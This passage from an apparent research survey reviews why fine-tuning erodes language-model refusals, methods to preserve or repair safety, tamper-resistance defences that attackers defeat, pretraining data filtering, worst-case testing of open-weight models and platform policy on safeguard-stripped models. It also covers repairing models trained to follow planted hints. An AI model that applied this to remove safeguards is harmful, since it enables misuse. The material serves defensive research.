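The effect requires a large change from refusing to answering, and training prompts that do not share a superficial feature that lets the model learn a narrow exception. In one comparison, a chat model initially refused 94 per cent of the prompts in a training set that had such a feature and 91 per cent in one that did not. It answered 5 per cent of harmful requests after training on the first set and 69 per cent after training on the second.

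Across three chat models, training of this kind raised the average harm score on AdvBench to between 2.1 and 2.8 on the five-point scale, while training on ordinary Alpaca data left it between 1.0 and 1.1. The trained Llama 3.1 8B model refused ordinary instructions about as often as before (3.5 per cent, compared with 3.0), so its behaviour had not changed on every kind of request.

This mechanism could affect users with no bad intentions. A clinic might fine-tune a chat model to stop it refusing legitimate questions about drug doses. If the model refused many of those questions and they varied enough in form, the training could meet both conditions. The experiments did not test such a case.

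Standard datasets probably don't weaken refusals mainly by teaching the model to comply with requests it used to refuse. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 2 per cent of a set of 100 Alpaca examples that a method from He and colleagues had picked out as damaging, so there were few refusals to unlearn. The paper leaves the underlying mechanism open.

### Where the explanations meet, and how to test them

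Some of the explanations may describe the same event. The last layers produce the model's choice of first token, so a change near the output and a change in the opening of an answer could be the same thing. The theory of curved training paths starts from the finding that safety depends on few weights and proposes how training reaches them. Several of the studies also suggest that a model can still represent harm internally after it has begun to comply.

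The explanations also disagree. Elasticity predicts a fast loss that slows down, whereas curvature predicts a slow loss that speeds up, and each is supported by results from one model. The content of the data matters little under elasticity but is decisive under learned compliance. Much of this apparent conflict over data comes from differences in training method. Alpaca examples barely affected Llama 3.1 8B's safety in *Safety Offset Learning*, which used LoRA, but removed most of its refusals in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, which used full fine-tuning. A LoRA run with 100 examples in the second paper also did little harm.

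A single experiment could compare the explanations by fine-tuning the same chat model on the same harmless data and changing one thing at a time:

| Change to the experiment | Explanation that predicts less safety erosion |
|---|---|
| Keep the first five answer tokens close to the starting model | Shallow safety training |
| Freeze the last few layers | A change near the output |
| Remove the part of every update that lies in sensitive directions, found once at the start | A small set of sensitive weights |
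| Do the same, but find the directions again at every step | Curvature, if the sensitive directions move |
| Leave out harmless prompts that the model initially refuses | Learned compliance |
| Start from a model with less pretraining but the same safety training | A pull back towards the pretrained model |

Olmo 3 would be a good candidate because its training stages are published, although someone would have to repeat the safety training for the last comparison. Whichever model is used must also lose a substantial share of its refusals in an unmodified run, and Gemma did not.

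Each restriction needs a control of the same size, such as freezing an equal number of middle layers, because any limit on training may preserve refusals by making the model learn less. For the same reason, the comparison should use versions with equal gains on the new task. If recomputing the sensitive directions at every step protected refusals and computing them once did not, that would be strong evidence that those directions move during training. If neither protected refusals, it would be more plausible that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism.

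So far, only the first of these changes has produced a clear positive result, in the Llama-2-7B-Chat experiments that constrained the opening tokens. Shallow safety training is therefore the explanation with the best direct support when the fine-tuning data is harmless, although the difference between Llama and Gemma remains unexplained.

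## Keeping and restoring safety

A user can preserve or restore a model's refusals by choosing the training data carefully, limiting how training changes the model, or repairing the model afterwards. One way to limit the changes is to constrain the first few answer tokens, which worked for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Every method has a drawback, usually lower accuracy on the new task or extra work.

### Adding safety examples to the data

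The simplest protection is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data, so that supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to refuse them. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2024) found that a few hundred such examples, about 3 per cent of the data, made Llama models much safer, but that too many made them refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data doesn't help every model. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, added public safety examples to the mathematics data for six chat models. The harmful response rate, averaged over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak, fell for all four Llama models but rose from 3.6 to 6.7 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 5.4 to 8.5 per cent for Gemma 2 9B.

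A model's original safety data might work better, but most developers don't publish them. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) uses the chat model to produce a substitute. The model writes requests on safety topics and answers them, and a program removes garbled, duplicate and off-topic requests. A guard model then flags unsafe answers, usually fewer than 10 per cent, and the method replaces them with safe ones. The resulting data make up 10 per cent of the training mixture. Corrected answers are over-represented because they cover the requests the model handles worst.

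The table gives average harmful response rates, in per cent, after training on five harmless tasks. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

| Chat model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

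Self-generated data lowered the rate by 0.45 to 31.86 points. BeaverTails made three of the four models far less safe, which Fang and colleagues attribute to noisy examples. Users should therefore check some of the examples in a dataset described as safety data before using it.

For Llama, the corrected answers mattered most. The rate was 5.91 per cent with the raw self-generated data. Leaving out the unsafe answers lowered it only to 4.99 per cent, but replacing them with corrected ones lowered it to 0.58. So the method partly adds new safety training instead of just preserving the old.

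Task accuracy changed by less than a point in most cases, but Mistral lost 9.3 points on a pronoun test and 4.2 on medical questions. Fang and colleagues measured task accuracy and harmful replies but not over-refusal, so some of the safety gain may come from excess caution. After mathematics training, Llama's harmful response rate on one set of jailbreaks rose from 0.86 to 8.07 per cent when the share of safety data increased from 10 to 30 per cent.

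### What the trade-off theory predicts

Fang and colleagues justify their method with a theorem from *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-Offs in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025). If safety examples make up a share r of the mixture, training minimises, up to a constant factor:

L = L_task + λ · L_safety, with λ = r/(1 − r)

A share of 10 per cent gives λ = 0.11, and 30 per cent gives 0.43. The theorem limits how far the fine-tuned model can fall short on the original safety data:

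safety gap ≤ O(1/λ) + O(mismatch in requests) + O(mismatch in answers)

The first term shrinks as safety gets more weight, which leaves relatively less weight for the task. The mismatch terms compare the safety data in the mixture with the original data, and increasing λ doesn't shrink them. Using more data from a poor safety dataset therefore can't make up for its low quality, which fits the BeaverTails results.

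The bound doesn't explain why 30 per cent was worse than 10, because it is only an upper limit with unknown constants, and the actual loss of safety can rise while the limit falls. Fang and colleagues understate the mismatch in requests when they call it minimal. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, their generated requests scored 0.455 against OLMo 2's real safety data, and the answers scored 0.646. Public datasets averaged 0.293 for requests and 0.244 for answers. A close match may not be necessary, since the generated data protected OLMo 2 about as well as its real safety data did (0.60 per cent harmful replies with the real data).

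### Gentler settings, penalties and prompts

Lower learning rates, larger batches and LoRA all tend to reduce the loss of refusals. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, which tested the first two, also proposes averaging the weights during training:

θ_avg ← m · θ_avg + (1 − m) · θ

If m is 0.99 and the average starts at the chat model's weights, those weights still make up 37 per cent of the average after 100 steps. Averaging slows movement in every direction, including those needed to learn the task.

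A KL penalty is more selective, but only on the prompts where the program computes it. The penalty in Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiment did not protect refusals after mathematics training. A user could compute it on harmful requests instead, with the starting chat model as the reference. Mixing in the chat model's own answers does nearly the same thing, because the average SFT loss on answers sampled from the chat model equals a KL divergence plus a constant:

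E[−log π(y | x)] = KL(π_chat ‖ π) + constant

So self-generated safety data, before any corrections, act as a KL penalty on safety prompts, and they work in an ordinary SFT trainer.

System prompts offer another protection that takes little effort. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu et al., 2024) recommends fine-tuning without a safety prompt (a system prompt that asks the model to be careful) and adding one at deployment. Fine-tuning with the safety prompt teaches the model to give the new kind of answer when that prompt is present, which can weaken the prompt's effect. Leaving it out makes the model more likely to respond to the prompt as it did before fine-tuning.

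However, safety prompts can reduce accuracy. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) added examples of refusals to the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model's harmful response rate on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 33 to 17 per cent, but its accuracy on school mathematics also fell, from 88 to 77 per cent.

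### Keeping updates away from refusals

Several methods try to let training change everything except what refusals depend on. Safe LoRA (Hsu and colleagues, 2024) does this by editing a finished LoRA update, layer by layer:

1. Subtract the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's. The difference, V, stands for what post-training added.
2. Build from V a matrix C that projects any update onto the directions V covers.
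3. Compare the projected update, C · ΔW, with the original update, ΔW, by cosine similarity.
4. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace the update with its projection. Otherwise, leave it alone.

Suppose V covers only the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the update is (1, −0.5). The update's projection is (0.12, 0.16), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.18. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA would replace the update with its projection, discarding most of the update.

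The method assumes that the path from pretrained model to chat model represents safety, but Ponkshe and colleagues found that the path's main directions contributed to mathematics as much as to safety. It also needs a safe chat model to start from, and Li and colleagues note that such methods work poorly for reasoning models that were not built from one.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, constrain the model's internal activity instead. They freeze all the weights and train small edits, δ, which the program adds to the activity at chosen layers. Before training, they find a few directions in the chat model's activity that carry refusal, and build a matrix P that projects onto them. The loss is:

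L = L_task + λ · average of ‖P · δ‖²

If refusal lies along the first axis and an edit is (0.3, 2), the penalty depends only on the 0.3 and equals 0.3²λ = 0.09λ. The program computes the penalty on the task data, but its effect may carry over to harmful requests because all edits at a layer come from the same small set of trained directions.

After harmless training, Llama 3.1 8B had these harmful response rates on AdvBench and accuracies on the new task, in per cent:

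| Training data | Harmful, LoRA | Harmful, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 36.0 | 3.5 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
| Medical questions | 35.0 | 4.0 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| General instructions | 37.0 | 4.8 | 82.7 | 80.4 |

The comparison changes both the type of fine-tuning and the penalty. A separate test varied only the penalty. Without it, the harmful response rate rose from 7 to 41 per cent, and the task score was 78.1. With λ = 0.1, the harmful response rate was 12 per cent and the task score was 77.2. With λ = 0.5, the harmful response rate stayed at 7 per cent, but the task score fell to 74.9. The LoRA baseline was also unusually harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the same model on school mathematics with LoRA and measured a harmful response rate of 6.9 per cent. Many users therefore have less to gain.

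Kim, Won and colleagues' own method, WSR-Tune, expresses the weights in new coordinates and then freezes some of those coordinates. Suppose two weights, 3 and 1, multiply two inputs that are nearly always equal on harmful requests. For the input (1, 1), the output is 3 + 1 = 4. Freezing only the first weight doesn't protect this output, because training can raise the second to 2 and change the output to 5. Freezing the sum of the weights and letting training change only their difference keeps the output at 4.

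WSR-Tune finds such combinations from the model's activity on safety examples. It then freezes the 10 per cent to which the loss on those examples is most sensitive, and trains the rest. The table compares it with other methods after mathematics training, as harmful response rate followed by task accuracy, in per cent:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8 / 41.2 | 9.3 / 12.1 | 3.6 / 67.3 |
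| Mixed-in safety examples | 13.6 / 38.4 | 6.2 / 14.0 | 6.7 / 67.7 |
| SN-Tune (freezes safety neurons) | 27.2 / 39.0 | 54.4 / 13.6 | 37.6 / 69.5 |
| SafeDelta (keeps selected weight changes) | 5.6 / 19.8 | 4.6 / 1.2 | 3.8 / 66.9 |
| Resta (adds a safety vector afterwards) | 10.6 / 36.9 | 6.7 / 10.6 | 1.8 / 66.9 |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9 / 39.0 | 5.6 / 13.7 | 2.7 / 70.8 |

SafeDelta made the Llama models safer mainly by undoing what they had learned. SN-Tune made all three less safe, which fits Wei and colleagues' suggestion that training bypasses frozen weights. WSR-Tune had the best balance, but the new coordinates may explain only a small part of it. On Llama 2 7B, freezing the same share of ordinary weights gave a harmful response rate of 9.2 per cent and an accuracy of 40.4 per cent. The gap was larger in another test, on a version of the model with extra safety training (34.0 against 14.7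 per cent).

Springer and colleagues object that training later curves towards sensitive directions. This objection is weaker against WSR-Tune and RefusalGuard because both apply their limits at every training step. But both identify the sensitive directions only once, so they could still fail if those directions move.

In RefusalGuard, the share of each update that fell along the refusal directions rose from 0.12 to 0.46 during ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B, much as the objection predicts. The directions also drifted by 0.31, on a scale from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (unrelated). With the penalty, which uses a fixed set of directions, the drift fell to 0.11 but did not stop.

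### Repairing a finished model

The cheapest repair is to move the fine-tuned weights part of the way back to the starting chat model:

θ = θ_start + s · (θ_tuned − θ_start)

A user can multiply the weight change from fine-tuning by a factor s, where s = 0 gives the original model and s = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. With LoRA, this only requires multiplying the product of the added matrices by s. No further training is needed, so the user can try several values and test each for safety and task accuracy. Behaviour may not change in proportion to s, and there may be no value that preserves both safety and task accuracy.

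Resta, a related method, adds a separate set of weight changes meant to restore safety. It halved Llama 2 7B's harmful response rate but did not lower Llama 2 13B's (10.0 per cent before, 10.3 after). With Gemma 2 9B, it improved safety by 0.8 points but reduced accuracy by 11.9 points.

Another option is a short round of training on refusals. A few safety examples restored refusals in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* that ten were enough for a reasoning model. If so few examples are enough, the model probably still has most of what it needs to refuse.

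Li and colleagues base their repair method, SafeReAct, on this idea. They looked for neurons that were important for reasoning but not for safety, and removed them from two reasoning models. Both became clearly safer, while removing a random 20 per cent of neurons made no difference. SafeReAct uses the reduced model only as a guide, training LoRA matrices so that the full model's activity on harmful requests resembles the reduced model's, while the full model's activity on reasoning problems stays as it was. At first only the safety part of the loss counts, and by the last of 300 steps both parts count equally.

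These are the results before and after the repair, in per cent:

| Model | Harmful, JailbreakBench | Harmful, XSTest | Accuracy, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33 → 0 | 8 → 2 | 88 → 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45 → 1 | 27 → 5 | 92 → 91 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43 → 0 | 19 → 4 | 93 → 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23 → 0 | 8 → 2 | 94 → 94 |

XSTest is the fairer test, because Li and colleagues used JailbreakBench to decide how many neurons to remove. SafeReAct also lowered a medical model's harmful response rate on JailbreakBench from 66 to 6 per cent, while the model's accuracy on medical questions fell from 77 to 74 per cent. On four reasoning models, refusals of harmless questions rose by at most two percentage points.

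### The safety tax on reasoning

Most safety training makes reasoning models worse at reasoning. Huang and colleagues called this loss the "safety tax" in a 2025 paper of that title. Xie and colleagues measured it on s1.1-7B, a reasoning model that initially gave safe replies to 38.3 per cent of harmful requests on average and scored 57.8 per cent on four reasoning tests. Supervised fine-tuning on any of three safety datasets raised the share of safe replies above 98 per cent, but cut the reasoning score to between 18.5 and 40.7 per cent.

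They suspected that the problem lay in the wording, since other models had written the examples. They therefore asked s1.1-7B to put each reasoning trace and answer into its own words, and kept the original wherever the rewrite ran too long or commented on the task. The table shows averages in per cent:

| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe replies, original | Safe replies, rewritten |
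|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered much of the lost ability, though even the best version remained nine points below the starting model. The training was fairly aggressive (five epochs of full fine-tuning at 2.5 times TRL's default learning rate), so a gentler run might preserve more ability. The averages also do not show that both models trained on R1-ACT still gave harmful replies to about 40 per cent of prompts on a fourth safety test.

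Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, also saw results that depended on which model wrote the training data. STAR-1, whose reasoning comes from DeepSeek-R1, raised the safety score of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised a Granite model's by only 0.02. Granite started out safer, which explains part of the difference. When they used reinforcement learning (REINFORCE++) instead, the distilled model became safer and slightly better at competition mathematics.

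Reinforcement learning avoids other models' wording, but with GRPO, collapsed groups are a particular problem for safety training. In tests by Chen and colleagues, half of the groups of eight answers to harmful requests were entirely unsafe. An entropy bonus, which some developers add to keep answers varied, can then make things worse. With a KL penalty of weight λ_KL and a bonus of weight λ_H, the best distribution over the unsafe answers is:

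π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^α, with α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

Suppose a model has two possible answers, both unsafe, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the two weights are equal, α is 0.5 and the probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33, which makes the model's answers more varied but no safer.

Their remedy, Beacon, adds an SFT loss on a safe reference answer to every harmful prompt, so training still moves the model towards refusal when every answer in a group is unsafe. For harmless prompts, the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores. A needless refusal that scores 1 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty therefore earns 0.6, instead of the 1 it would earn on safety alone. The KL penalty applies only to harmless prompts, because training is meant to change the model's behaviour on harmful ones.

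Chen and colleagues averaged harmful response rates on three tests with the over-refusal rate. For Qwen3-8B, this average fell from 19.6 per cent to 15.5 with plain GRPO and to 1.9 with Beacon, which also raised reasoning accuracy from 76.1 per cent to 80.6. But ThinkSafe, the SFT method that supplied Beacon's training data, reduced the average to 4.5 per cent and raised accuracy to 78.4, so the reference answers probably account for much of the gain. Beacon's advantage is clearer on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Plain GRPO made that model refuse 25.6 per cent of harmless questions and lowered its reasoning accuracy by 4.4 points. With Beacon, it refused 0.4 per cent and lost no accuracy.

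### Whether a repair lasts

After a model is repaired, the same team or someone who downloads it may fine-tune it again. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well repairs survive this. They trained models to follow planted hints to wrong answers, removed this behaviour with several methods, and then trained the models on 6,000 harmless reasoning examples.

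PEARL is a form of GRPO that also starts some answers from the middle of a recorded bad answer. The model has to continue from there and is rewarded only for what it adds, so it learns to recover after a bad start. Training Llama to return to a refusal after a harmful opening uses the same idea.

The table shows how often the hint changed a correct answer to the planted wrong one, in per cent, before and after the harmless training:

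| Repair method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9 → 11.1 | 3.9 → 4.5 |
| GRPO | 6.6 → 12.4 | 74.8 → 5.2 |
| PEARL | 2.0 → 4.1 | 1.6 → 4.0 |

On gpt-oss-20b, the habit roughly doubled with every method, so PEARL's advantage comes from starting lower. (GRPO had failed outright on the smaller model, and the harmless training itself removed most of the habit.)

PEARL repairs held up better under further training on data that encouraged the bad behaviour. When models that insecure code had made broadly misaligned were repaired and then trained on more such code, their rate of misaligned answers reached 14.8 per cent after an SFT repair and 6.3 per cent after GRPO, but stayed below 2 per cent after PEARL. However, the SFT repair of the hint habit in Qwen3-4B lasted better than PEARL's under longer training of this kind. None of these experiments measured refusals, so it has yet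 to be shown that PEARL would make refusals last.

### An order for applying these methods

No study has compared all these methods on the same model and data. A sensible order is to begin with those that are cheap and easy to undo:

1. *Test the starting chat model* for harmful replies and over-refusal. If it rarely refuses, it needs safety training more than protection.
2. *Choose gentle settings.* Use LoRA with a moderate learning rate and an effective batch size well above 8, and leave any safety prompt out of the training data.
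3. *Add safety examples in the model's own words,* at about 10 per cent of the mixture. For 5,000 insurance letters, that means about 556 examples. A person or guard model should check the answers and correct unsafe ones.
4. *Test the result with the deployment prompt,* including the safety prompt. If harmful replies have increased too much, scale the LoRA update back and test several values of s.
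5. *Train briefly on refusals* if scaling back costs too much accuracy. For a reasoning model, SafeReAct is the better-tested option, and any other safety data should be in the model's own words.
6. *Constrain the updates* if the problem returns with every new run. RefusalGuard and WSR-Tune need custom training code, which is worthwhile mainly for a team that fine-tunes often.
7. *Repeat the safety tests after every later round of fine-tuning,* because an earlier repair may not survive it.

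## Deliberate removal of safeguards and what developers can build in

Mixing in safety examples or repairing a model afterwards works only if the person doing the fine-tuning wants to keep its refusals. Anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, although many users lack the skill or the incentive to try. Users without the skill can download a modified copy if someone else has published one. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with their refusals removed, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

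### What modification does to released models

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of modification. Two involved fine-tuning on harmless text, one with LoRA and one updating all the weights. Six involved training intended to make the model give harmful answers. The last altered the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing its weights. A safety judge used StrongREJECT's rubric to score the replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful).

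A model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted only versions that lost at most 10 per cent of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the most harmful fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B scored 18 per cent on the test, down from the original model's 59 per cent.

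Even with the cap, the worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 for every model, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before any modification. The smallest models scored somewhat lower, mainly because their harmful answers were vaguer, not because they refused more. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test, in which Llama 3 70B reached 0.93.

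Harmless fine-tuning did much less damage than deliberate modification. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.35 on average after the two harmless kinds and 0.85 after the seven deliberate ones. A typical user would probably see a score below 0.35 with the same harmless data, because Hossain and colleagues searched for the most damaging training settings in those cases too. But their harmless text was ordinary prose, and the instruction data that many users train on may weaken refusals more.

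Ordinary post-training gave no consistent protection. After modification, the released Qwen3 models were generally less harmful than their pretrained versions (0.76 against 0.84 on average for the 4-billion-parameter model). The Llama 3 chat models were more harmful than their pretrained versions, because they refused about as often but wrote better answers when they complied.

### Refusals meant to survive training

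Some researchers try to make refusals hard to train away. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) defines the problem with two quantities. The harmful loss, L_h, is a model's average prediction loss on answers that fulfil harmful requests, and the capability loss, L_c, is its average loss on ordinary tasks. An attacker wants both to be low. A defence can keep L_h high despite further training, or make L_c rise as L_h falls, so that a model trained to comply becomes useless.

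Booster, one of the defences in TamperBench, takes the first approach. During safety training, it penalises the progress that a single step of harmful fine-tuning would make. In simplified form, the loss is:

L = L_safety + λ · [ L_h(θ) − L_h(θ − α · ∇L_h(θ)) ]

θ is the model's weights, α is the size of the simulated step and λ scales the penalty. Suppose L_h is 3.0 and one harmful step would lower it to 2.4. The penalty is then 0.6λ, and safety training moves the weights to values where the same step lowers L_h by less. But the formula covers only one step, and someone who has the weights can take as many as they like.

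Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models of about 8 billion parameters, with their inventors' recommended settings. Four, including Booster, changed the average score after deliberate modification by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1 without preventing them from becoming harmful. The seventh, TAR, which simulates attacks during training, lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

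The defences worked better against a much milder form of harmful training. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings, it reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength training, every tuned defence still left a score of 0.82 or higher. A separately published version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, hardened with a method called CRL, scored 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary model. It did no better than the ordinary model under deliberate modification. These defences may therefore help users who weaken a model by accident more than they hinder people who do it on purpose.

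A review by Casper and colleagues, cited in *TamperBench*, found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers typically break the best defences within several hundred. Developers can easily test too few kinds of attack, or attacks that are too weak.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes leaving most of a model's weights open to training and protecting a small part that matters for safety, for example by freezing or encrypting it. Its threat model excludes anyone who deletes, bypasses or replaces the protected part, because it assumes that doing so takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. If that assumption is wrong for a given model, the protection fails. A model protected this way would also be less open, since users could no longer change all of it.

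### Models that never learned the dangerous knowledge

Even without refusals, a model can help only as far as its capabilities allow. Developers can therefore remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, leaving less for later users to extract. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with and some without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

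Their filter first searched each document for terms from a list. Over 90 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier could then select which of the rest to remove, using less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the search, 8.42 per cent of the main pretraining data.

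O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Many were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for chance, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models scored no better than chance in one format. They showed no apparent loss of general ability.

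The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over ten times as much as the best post-training defences withstood. The comparison method was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful material scrambles its internal activity. The two protections failed in different places:

| Test | Filtered pretraining data | Circuit breaking |
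|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | Knowledge stayed low | Failed quickly |
| Fine-tuning on the missing biology | Largely held for 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Fine-tuning combined with such a passage | Failed | Failed |

A model with both protections did well overall on the first three kinds of test, but no model withstood the last one. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the subject to the training data, and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

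They concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because someone who can run 100 steps can usually run more. They expect good data to be harder to get. The biology dataset and its companion tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

Filtering also protects only against certain harms. Earlier experiments with filtering toxic text did not produce models that reliably resisted attacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to comply. A filtered model can therefore lose its refusals as easily as any other. After fine-tuning, it might try to answer a question about biological weapons and get it wrong, yet still write a competent fraudulent email. The models in this study were small and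 had no chat training, so it is uncertain how well the result carries over to the most capable models.

### Testing the worst case before release

Testing the released model for refusals says little about what it could do once somebody has removed them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI addressed this before it released gpt-oss. The procedure, in outline, was:

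1. Decide whom to guard against. The team assumed a skilled group with millions of dollars for computation but without the means to build such a model from scratch.
2. Make an internal version that no longer refuses, and check that it has kept its abilities.
3. Train it to be as capable as possible in the areas of greatest concern, here biology and cybersecurity.
4. Compare the result with models that are already available, with human experts and with a danger threshold fixed in advance.

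The internal version refused almost nothing. In biology, it scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one test and lower on the others. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" risk threshold. In tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open model with access to a web browser. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

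The study also suggests that filtering out only part of the biology-related data achieves little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets when pretraining gpt-oss, but not when pretraining o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which removed nearly all the relevant text.

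A worst-case test shows only what the testers managed to bring out. Wallace and colleagues say their training data were limited and their tools simple, so others might get more from the model. They also did not give rival open models the same extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

Comparing new models with existing ones raises a harder problem. If every developer releases a model only slightly more capable than the last open one, each release adds little risk, but together the releases can pass any threshold. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend judging absolute risk as well. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level.

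Open models have since become much more capable. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports Anthropic's September 2026 tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The model produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In a separate test, with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request. Anthropic is a competitor of Z.AI and ran these tests after the model was already public.

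Two months later, Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI published guidelines for such releases, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework argues that developers of open models should set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities than developers of closed ones, because they lose control of the model after release.

### What hosting platforms do

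Hosting platforms can at least make modified models harder to find. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals is not necessarily designed for any of these purposes, so the policy does not clearly cover most such models. In July 2026, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on the site labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Uploaders supply these labels, so the count does not establish how many of the models have actually lost their safeguards.

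In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. It left up other models marketed for the same purpose. It also left up another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards from the same uploader, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The company did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only one. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* found a similar gap between policy and practice for image tools on the site. Hugging Face bans non-consensual intimate images, but only 3 per cent of the audited tools showed any sign of checking their output.

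People disagree about whether taking down models stripped of their safeguards would help much. The security researcher Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can strip out safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the resulting models to everyone. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards replies that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Some people have legitimate uses for such models, including researchers who study refusals and security staff whose ordinary questions a chat model declines. A rule based on a model's advertised purpose would leave many of these users unaffected, but uploaders could get around it by changing the description.

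### Who is responsible under EU law

The EU's AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model duties such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. Someone who modifies the model can also become a provider, with duties limited to the modification. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this of more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

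Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to the threshold. Full fine-tuning needs about as much computation per token as pretraining, so for a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion. Three passes over 5,000 insurance letters of 500 tokens each come to 7.5 million tokens, less than a 600,000th of that. Ordinary users therefore avoid a good deal of paperwork. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. Removing refusals also takes very little training, so the people who do it will almost never count as providers of a new model.

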